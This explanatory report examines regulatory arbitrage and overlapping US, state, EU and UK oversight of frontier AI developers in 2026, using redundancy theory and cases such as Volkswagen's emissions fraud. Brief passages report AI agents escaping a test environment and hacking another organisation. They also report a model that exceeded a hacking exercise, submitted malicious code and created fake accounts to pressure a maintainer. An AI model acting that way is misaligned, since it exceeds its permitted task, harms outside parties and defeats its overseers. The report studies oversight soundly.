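# Regulatory arbitrage when oversight of frontier AI is split across many agencies

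## Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a firm's legal form, location or activity so that it comes under lighter rules or a more lenient overseer while the risk stays the same. The term comes from finance, where an American bank can change its main supervisor by changing its licence. The same concern now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Several public bodies in the United States and others abroad oversee these companies, and private auditors will soon join them, but none has full charge. Multiple overseers might catch more failures than a single regulator would, or a developer might be able to settle under the most lenient one. The outcome depends a good deal on what each overseer can do.

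Congress has debated AI bills but passed no general AI law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Washington has therefore relied on statutes written for other industries and purposes. That approach came under strain in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation's system. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Gold, reporting for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, found little agreement even inside the White House on who is responsible for AI oversight.

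### What each American body can do

An overseer may have any of four powers: to see a model or the developer's records about it, to run its own tests on the model, to stop or reverse a release, and to punish the developer through fines, lawsuits or the loss of public contracts. In the United States, these powers are mostly held by different bodies.

| Body | See | Test | Stop a release | Punish |
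|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees; cyber capability | No | No |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy | Only through the voluntary federal scheme | No | No | No |
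| Treasury | Only through the voluntary federal scheme | No | No | No |
| Pentagon | As a customer | As a customer | No | Can shut a supplier out of defence work |
| Commerce Department, through export controls | Through licence applications | No | Yes, on national security grounds | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency | Can demand documents | No | Only by an order at the end of a legal case | Yes, for unfair or deceptive conduct |
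| Authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Plans and reports, not the model | No | No | Fines |

Most of the industry regards CAISI as its natural point of contact. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older abbreviation is still the familiar one. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. It is very small; in August, Gold put its staff at roughly 30 and its yearly funding at under $15 million. A November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave the budget as $10 million.

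In October Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions, built in partnership with the centre, to measure how far a model helps a novice with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. As FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models answered most questions even where they had recognised a possible harmful use. A government tester can take such a result to the developer or to other officials, but it cannot order the developer to change anything.

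Some officials would rather send testing through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others object that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. The NSA sees its own role as broad. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

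The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has influence mainly through other agencies. Citing The Information, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that in the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly. The president made the Treasury responsible for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share and repair software flaws that AI finds, and for helping to design the voluntary testing scheme. Neither task gives the Treasury authority over a model's release.

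The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, deals with frontier developers chiefly as a buyer. It can set conditions for its own purchases and refuse a supplier that will not meet them. Export law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. A model that anyone can use online reaches both, so export controls can in effect restrict its release. The FTC usually acts after a product is on the market. It can investigate and sue a developer that makes false claims about safety, but it has no programme for checking frontier models before release.

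### Executive Order 14409

The main federal instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It sets up a two-part procedure. In the first part, agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

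The second part is an offer to developers, who may decline it without breaking any rule. A company may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may help the government choose those partners. The public release may come after this limited one. The order also states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission before release.

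Because the threshold depends on cyber capability, a model could be worrying in biology or chemistry and still fall outside the scheme. CAISI's agreements with developers can cover those subjects, but the order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, in the sense of getting models to reflect human values, and towards security against attack. It also noted that large developers might stay out, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse.

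Outsiders cannot easily judge how large those gaps are. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, and Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

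Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to aim for and developers what to train on. But Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A scheme with several agencies can still have a single point of failure if one agency alone makes the key decision.

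### The state laws

Three states have gone further than Washington by passing laws that impose duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 elementary arithmetic operations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

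"Catastrophic" has a fairly narrow meaning here. In the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, it covers mass casualties or mass property damage to which a model materially contributes by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Illinois also adds yearly independent audits, stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting, and a ban on AI regulation by its cities and counties.

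In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, and must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In New York, developers will report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once the state's requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

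None of these offices has the power to approve models. Before the Illinois bill became law, the law firm Akerman likened it to federal securities regulation, in which companies must disclose information and the public and others judge it for themselves. If a developer publishes a modest plan and follows it, the state has little to object to. Still, the developer's public promise gives an attorney general something to enforce, unlike the voluntary federal scheme. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a wider consensus on such safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

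### Three episodes from 2026

On May 5 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had agreements with all the leading American developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the executive order the president was planning to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. This interference came from inside the government, and no developer had objected to CAISI or sought another tester. It kept the body with the most relevant expertise out of the discussion while other agencies decided how testing would work.

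The centre has not recovered since. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its own research, and by November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and attention. The White House has also added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

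In April Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be too dangerous. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend access to Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. At about the same time the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its next model to partners that the government had approved. Anthropic said the government's actions were overblown and had little technical basis, and OpenAI said the approach could not last. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

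So the government stopped a release in the same month that the president signed an order disclaiming any power to require permission. It had to rely on trade law to do so. The advantage was speed, which may matter more than anything else when a model is dangerous. But the bargaining took place in private and left no general standard for other developers to follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

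The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier in the year over the company's refusal to lift limits on the military use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Yet Anthropic kept working closely with the White House while it fought the label in court, and President Trump told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. While the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping safeguards, another part of the government suspended the company's models in June because their safeguards looked too weak.

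The courts have split as well. In August a federal court in California found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

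### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has given all four powers to a single body, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters.

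Britain, by contrast, has a strong testing body but no comparable power to compel developers. Its AI Security Institute opened in 2023 and has about three times CAISI's staff and, according to Associated Press figures, about eight times its budget. Gold describes it as a widely acknowledged world leader in testing AI models. It works with developers by agreement and cannot block a model or fine its developer. Most of the models it would want to examine come from American firms, so its work depends on their continued cooperation.

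## Overlapping regulators and a choice of regulator

The number of regulators is a poor guide to how strictly they can hold a developer to account. A company that must satisfy three regulators is in a very different position from one that may pick one of the three, even if the agencies and their powers are the same.

Jurisdiction is *overlapping* when two or more overseers have authority over the same conduct and the firm must satisfy all of them. It is *elective* when the firm can choose which of two or more overseers it answers to. It is *divided* when each overseer has authority over a separate area, which leaves a gap wherever no overseer has authority.

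Oversight of American food safety is largely divided by product. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe how the Food and Drug Administration sets standards for almost all foods, while the Department of Agriculture does so for meat, poultry and processed eggs. Overlap is strongest when any of several agencies can block the same project, as when a company that wants to build a power line across federal land may need approval from each of them. American banks have an elective system, in which they choose their regulator by choosing their licence.

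### The strictest standard or the weakest

Suppose three overseers regulate the same duty, such as testing a model before release, and their standards have strictness 3, 5 and 8 on a common scale. If all three have authority over the firm, it must meet the strictest standard, max(3, 5, 8) = 8, which also satisfies the other two. If the firm may choose its overseer, it need only meet the weakest, min(3, 5, 8) = 3. For n overseers with standards s1 to sn, the firm must meet max(s1, ..., sn) when they overlap and min(s1, ..., sn) when it may choose.

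Under divided jurisdiction, the overseer at 3 might be responsible for cyberattacks, the one at 5 for chemical and biological weapons, and the one at 8 for models that escape their developer's control. Each of these areas then has its own standard, and no standard covers dangers that fall outside all three.

The difference matters most when somebody proposes to add another overseer.

| Jurisdiction | Standard with overseers at 3, 5 and 8 | After adding an overseer at 1 | After adding an overseer at 10 |
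|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Elective | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Divided | 3, 5 or 8, depending on the part; none in a gap | 1 in the new overseer's part | 10 in the new overseer's part |

Adding a regulator can only raise the standard or leave it unchanged if firms must satisfy every regulator, and can only lower it or leave it unchanged if they can choose one. The effect of reforming an existing agency also depends on whether firms have a choice. Raising the weakest standard from 3 to 4 helps if firms can choose their regulator but makes no difference if they must satisfy all three.

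The minimum rule describes what a firm is free to do, but a firm might still prefer a strict overseer, for example because its customers trust that overseer more. Both rules also assume that one number can express how strict an overseer is, while real regulators impose several duties at once. Suppose agency A's strictness is 8 on testing and 2 on incident reporting, and agency B's is 3 on testing and 7 on reporting. A firm subject to both must meet 8 and 7, which together are more than either agency demands. A firm that chooses one agency for everything must meet 8 and 2, or 3 and 7, so it faces a strict standard on one duty either way. Only a firm that can choose an agency separately for each duty can reduce its requirements to 3 and 2.

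Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, makes the same point about whole legal systems. The more freely a company can pick individual laws, the more room it has to exploit differences between them. When laws come as a bundle, a company that moves to benefit from one law must also accept the rest.

Sometimes a company cannot satisfy every agency, for example if one requires it to publish what another requires it to keep secret. The maximum rule then doesn't determine what the company should do. Anthropic came fairly close to this position in 2026, when the Pentagon and the Commerce Department objected to its safeguards for opposite reasons.

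### How a legislature splits authority

The standard legal analysis of shared authority begins with the legislature. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, draws on his 2006 article about overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction, the latter meaning areas that no agency clearly controls. He imagines Congress dividing a policy field between agencies A and B. Congress can make each agency's authority exclusive or let them share it, and it can cover the whole field or only part of it.

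This produces four schemes. Congress can divide jurisdiction by giving each agency exclusive authority over its part of the field, either covering the whole field or leaving a gap. It can also have agencies share authority, either over the whole field, so that at least one agency can act on any matter, or over only part of it, so that a firm faces two agencies on one matter and none on another. Gersen adds that it will usually be unclear whether such a gap exists and how large it is.

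The four schemes do not determine whether a firm can choose its regulator. If A and B share authority, a firm may have to satisfy both, or it may be able to avoid oversight by B by registering with A. The statute could list the same two agencies in either case. Whether the firm has a choice under a shared scheme therefore depends on whether it can remove one of the overseers through a step it controls.

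Gersen's analysis also exposes a weakness in the maximum rule, which holds only if each overseer enforces its standard as firmly as it would alone. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, allows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to enforce some of each other's rules. Adding a second enforcer can make enforcement less likely, because bringing a case is expensive and each commission may hope that the other will pay for it. An agency that would have acted if it were the only enforcer may therefore wait, and in the worst case neither acts. The firm then faces less than the strictest standard on the books, without having chosen its regulator.

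Congress can give another body the power to break such a deadlock. Under Dodd-Frank, a council of financial regulators can, by majority vote, require an agency to take enforcement action against certain firms that run payment and clearing systems. Gersen cautions that this makes it harder to tell which body is responsible for what happens.

### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what regulatory arbitrage covers. He objects that applying the term to every kind of legal avoidance, as some writers do, encourages a fatalistic view that all regulation is futile. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives a narrower meaning, in which regulatory arbitrage targets the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman repeats an example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer,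 in which a company that would otherwise incorporate in Delaware does so in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business.

A frontier developer's move to lighter rules counts as arbitrage only if the risk from its models stays the same, because that risk is the substance that matters to the public. This test excludes several kinds of conduct that people often confuse with arbitrage.

*Compliance planning* means finding the cheapest way to satisfy a rule that still applies, or changing the activity so that the risk actually falls. A company that drops a dangerous feature to avoid a licensing requirement has done roughly what the legislature wanted. Planning and arbitrage may both be lawful, so the difference between them lies in what happens to the risk.

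*Capture* happens when a firm stays with its overseer, but the overseer comes to serve the firm it is supposed to supervise. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) treats capture as a strategy, separate from arbitrage, that companies may use while governments compete over AI rules. The two strategies can work together, though. A firm that could leave may win concessions merely by threatening to, so the option to leave may have an effect even when no firm moves.

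*Lobbying for a weaker law* is an attempt to change the rule itself, usually for competitors as well. Pollman notes that companies may need to lobby when the law is generally prohibitive for a new business model, because arbitrage between jurisdictions then gains them little.

*Evasion* means breaking a rule that applies, usually while hiding the fact. The ride-hailing company Uber engaged in arbitrage when it relied on a real ambiguity in the law to class its drivers as independent contractors. This kept it clear of many costs of employment law while passengers got much the same service. Uber also evaded enforcement with Greyball, a tool it built to identify officials posing as customers, show them a fake version of the app and block them from booking rides. The legal scholar Leo Katz calls conduct on the uncertain line between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision".

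### Four ways to reach a lighter regime

A firm can change its licence or legal status while keeping its business, as a bank does when it swaps one charter for another. Pandora, an online music service, tried something similar when it bought a broadcast radio station to count as a mixed-use company and pay lower royalties.

A company can *move the transaction* without relocating. Before the European Union's new privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Those users' data then came under less strict privacy law.

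A developer can move its company to another jurisdiction. After litigation in the Netherlands, the founders of the file-sharing service Kazaa sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law. A developer may only need to change its place of incorporation, and its engineers and customers can stay where they are.

A developer can also *stay just outside the regulatory perimeter*, the boundary around the firms, products or activities that a rule covers. For example, it could stop a training run slightly below the state AI laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. This is arbitrage if the resulting model is about as dangerous as models above the threshold. If the model is substantially less capable, the developer has reduced the risk, and this is closer to compliance planning.

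Pollman uses the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories, often within one country. Facebook and Kazaa did the first, and Pandora did the second. Even when each agency formally has its own products, a firm can in effect choose its regulator if it can redesign a product so that it falls into another category.

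### Hard cases

A developer covered by the AI laws of both California and New York faces overlapping jurisdiction. Each state acts only on its own behalf, but the same model can be on sale in both, and one serious incident can trigger both laws. Once New York's stricter 72-hour reporting deadline is in force, the developer must meet it and still report to California. The developer has some choice of regulator, since withdrawing from New York might free it from the 72-hour deadline, but that would mean leaving a very large market.

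If two agencies have the same power but the one with a standard of 8 always defers to the one with a standard of 5, the firm faces a standard of 5, whatever the statute provides. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that giving two agencies the same job most often leads one of them to abdicate. Deference alone does not give the firm a choice. In antitrust law, the Justice Department and the FTC have to settle between themselves which will lead. The firm would have a choice if each agency deferred to whichever had opened a file first and the firm could decide where to file. Jurisdiction would then be elective, even though it looked overlapping in the law.

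Two agencies may also have legal authority over a firm when only one has the staff to use it. The firm then has one working regulator, and the other agency does not yet provide a second check. The FTC, which has legal powers over frontier developers but no testing programme, is a partial example. Unused authority still has some value, because a legislature can fund it later and a firm that expects this may behave more carefully.

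A voluntary scheme is elective, but one of the options is to have no overseer. If that option counts as strictness 0, the lowest available standard is min(0, 3, 5, 8) = 0. The federal testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 has this structure. Developers may still join because they want the government's help or fear what it will do if they refuse, and the export controls of June 2026 gave them some reason for that fear. If refusal reliably led to a compulsory review at strictness 4, that 4 would replace the 0, and the lowest available standard would be 3.

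These cases are easier to sort one function at a time. Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, count agencies as overlapping only where they share both a subject and a function, such as setting standards, issuing permits or enforcing them. For American wetlands, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers jointly write the guidelines for permits to fill in land. They share permitting much less equally, because the Corps issues the permits and the EPA has only a limited power to override its decisions.

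Oversight of frontier AI is mixed in the same way. A developer covered by several state laws has overlapping duties to report incidents, while federal testing before release is voluntary. The NSA's director alone makes the decision on the cyber threshold. Illinois requires an audit, but a developer that hires its own auditor still chooses its overseer. A company could therefore have to report a disaster in the United States within 72 hours even though it never had to let an American agency test the model that caused it.

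## Whether several regulators catch more failures

Adding a regulator that a firm cannot avoid never lowers the standard on paper, but it may or may not catch more failures. Political scientists have argued about this since 1969, when Martin Landau published "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", which disputed the belief that when two agencies do the same job, one is unnecessary. Landau begins with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder. The pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft because a commercial airliner "is a very redundant system".

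### The case for duplication

Engineers call a part redundant if another part can do its work when it fails. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea its modern form in 1956, while working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the solution, which was to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the majority answer. The system could then be more reliable than any machine in it.

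Landau applied this to government. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he points out that reliability rises geometrically while the number of backups rises only arithmetically, so the extra cost may be quite manageable. Duplication can also reveal mistakes that an agency working alone might never notice. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error at all.

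Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) developed the theory further. One of its examples, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, is a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and a fault in one does not affect the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit reduces this to one in a thousand.

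Suppose each of n overseers catches a given failure with probability p. If their errors are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.6, one overseer catches 60 percent of failures, two catch 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent, and three catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 percent. To match three overseers, a single agency would have to cut its misses from 40 percent to 6.4 percent, which is probably much harder than setting up two more agencies that each catch 60 percent.

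As an argument for having several regulators, this needs four premises:

1. Each overseer catches some failures.
2. Their errors are independent, so a failure that one overseer misses is no harder than average for the others to catch.
3. Each overseer keeps up its effort when it knows that others are watching too.
4. A finding by one overseer leads to action.

The formula also assumes that all n overseers examine the same conduct. If developers choose their regulator, or agencies divide jurisdiction between them, only one agency examines any particular matter, so n = 1 however many agencies there are.

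### Overseers that add nothing, or add danger

An overseer with no staff, no access or no technical skill has a p close to zero and adds almost nothing, and this may go unnoticed for a long time. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which relied mainly on one slide and kept a second in reserve. American aviation regulators complained in 1995 that the second slide could fail without anyone noticing because the system rarely used it, which left the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. Similarly, nobody really knows whether an agency that seldom uses its legal authority could do the job.

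An extra part can also cause an accident. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. His simplest example is a jet airliner. Another engine helps if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Sagan supposes that 40 percent of engine failures are destructive in this way.

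Suppose each engine on an aircraft fails on 1 percent of flights, far more often than real engines do, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With one engine, the aircraft is lost on 1 percent of flights. With two, it is lost on about 0.8 percent, nearly always because of a destructive failure. With three, it is lost on about 1.2 percent, more than with a single engine. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put two engines on the 777.

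Testing an AI model's dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, and each additional tester adds to the risk. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident did no real-world harm, and it has since tightened its security.

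### Shared blind spots

The arithmetic depends mostly on the assumption that failures are independent, which is often false even for machines. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. Engineers had considered this so unlikely that pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. But the plane had flown through volcanic ash, which clogged every engine, and the engines restarted only when the plane dropped out of the cloud. Downer also describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. A number too large for the guidance computer made it shut down and hand over to an identical backup, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

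Suppose all the overseers use the same method, which cannot detect a quarter of all failures. Each overseer still catches 60 percent of failures overall, so it must catch 80 percent of the detectable ones (0.6 ÷ 0.75). Three overseers catch 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent of the detectable failures, which is 74.4 percent of the total. A fourth would add less than half a percentage point, and no number of overseers could catch more than 75 percent. A NASA technical report, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk from a cause common to all the parts.

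Adding one overseer that uses a different method can catch more failures than adding two that share the first one's blind spot. Suppose one of these overseers is paired with another that works differently and catches 60 percent of failures of every kind, including those the first cannot detect. Together they catch 84 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the three that share a blind spot.

Regulators that rely on the same kind of test can miss the same failure, as happened with Volkswagen's emissions fraud. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and California's Air Resources Board both had to approve the cars, but they missed the cheat for years because both relied on laboratory tests. Researchers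 at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The overlap became useful after that. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's engineers kept testing and found that the recall had not fixed the problem. The two agencies then withheld approval of the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

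Volkswagen had sold far more of these cars in Europe, where approval from an authority in any one of the 28 member states allowed a car model to be sold throughout the European Union. Carmakers could choose which authority to ask. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that no European authority had searched for such software before the American disclosures, even though the European Commission's research centre had been measuring large gaps between road and laboratory emissions for years.

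The American result may not be due to overlap alone, because American limits on nitrogen oxides were tighter, California had an unusually capable laboratory, and people who were not regulators ran the decisive test. The case is fairly strong evidence that it helps to have a second test method and a second agency that will not accept the company's first explanation.

### Whether overseers keep up their effort

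People may become less reliable when they know others are doing the same job. Sagan calls this "social shirking" and thinks engineers overlook it because their backup parts, such as a second jet engine, are unaware of one another, while agencies know who else is on duty. Overseers also have a financial reason to hold back, which Gersen identified in shared enforcement, because each can wait for another to pay for the work.

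*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) formally models a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their aims may differ from the politician's. Redundancy can help the politician when none of the agencies shares the politician's aims. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares them, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would. By the same reasoning, a legislature that wants thorough AI testing gains most from a second tester when it distrusts the first. If the first is already keen to test thoroughly, it may start leaving work to the second. Ting also finds that duplication can be unnecessary when the politician can take the task away from an agency that disappoints.

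The drop in effort has to be large before it cancels the benefit of having several overseers. If three overseers each catch 25 percent of failures instead of 60 percent, together they catch 1 − 0.75³ = 57.8 percent, slightly fewer than one did alone. The break-even point is about 26 percent each. If each catches 30 percent, half as many as before, together they still catch 65.7 percent, but the public is paying for three agencies to get a small improvement on one.

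The firm may relax as well. Sagan calls this overcompensation and gives the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion as an example. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, managers at the manufacturer wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. The official inquiry put more weight on pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasized a culture that had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. Sagan's account does at least explain why the managers dropped their objection when they did. A frontier developer that expects two governments and an auditor to check its model might likewise spend less time on its own checks.

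It is harder to establish how often redundancy backfires in practice. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including failures with a common cause. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that the danger is real and adds other ways a bigger force could do worse, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews suggest that such effects occurred at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn objects that this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan's argument about regulators seems best read the same way. It gives reasons why the simple formula is too optimistic, but doesn't settle whether three overseers would do better or worse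 than one.

### From a finding to action

Giving one overseer more authority to act can prevent as many failures as adding two agencies, because detecting a failure doesn't prevent it unless someone responds. Suppose three overseers together catch 93.6 percent of failures, but someone acts on only half of their findings. They prevent 46.8 percent of failures. A single overseer that catches 60 percent and gets action on 80 percent of its findings prevents 48 percent.

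Acting on every finding also blocks some sound models, because overseers sometimes raise false alarms. If each of three overseers has a 10 percent chance of flagging a sound model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent. The problem grows when real failures are rare. Suppose five of 100 models have a serious fault. If any of the three overseers can stop a release, they would on average stop nearly all of the five faulty models but also about 26 of the 95 sound ones. Officials who find that most alarms are false may begin to ignore them.

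One remedy is to require a minimum number of regulators to agree. *Redundancy in Decision-Making Systems* shows how to calculate how many of n independent detectors should have to agree to minimize the chance of a wrong decision. The comparison below applies this method to the figures used here.

| Rule for acting | Real failures caught | False alarms on sound models |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 60% | 10% |
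| Any one of three | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three regulators to flag a problem catches modestly more failures than relying on one regulator, and it removes most of the false alarms that come from acting whenever any one of the three flags a problem. It also loses most of the extra detection that the any-one rule provides. The any-one rule is probably still worth the extra false alarms if a missed failure could kill thousands of people and a false alarm delays a product by a month, but probably not if both kinds of error cause only ordinary commercial losses.

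The Wells Fargo scandal is the best-known case of an outsider acting first. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had examiners permanently assigned to the bank. The OCC's review, published in 2017, found that the agency knew by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives but did not take timely and effective action. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices in December 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. The OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced penalties in September 2016, together with the city attorney's settlement.

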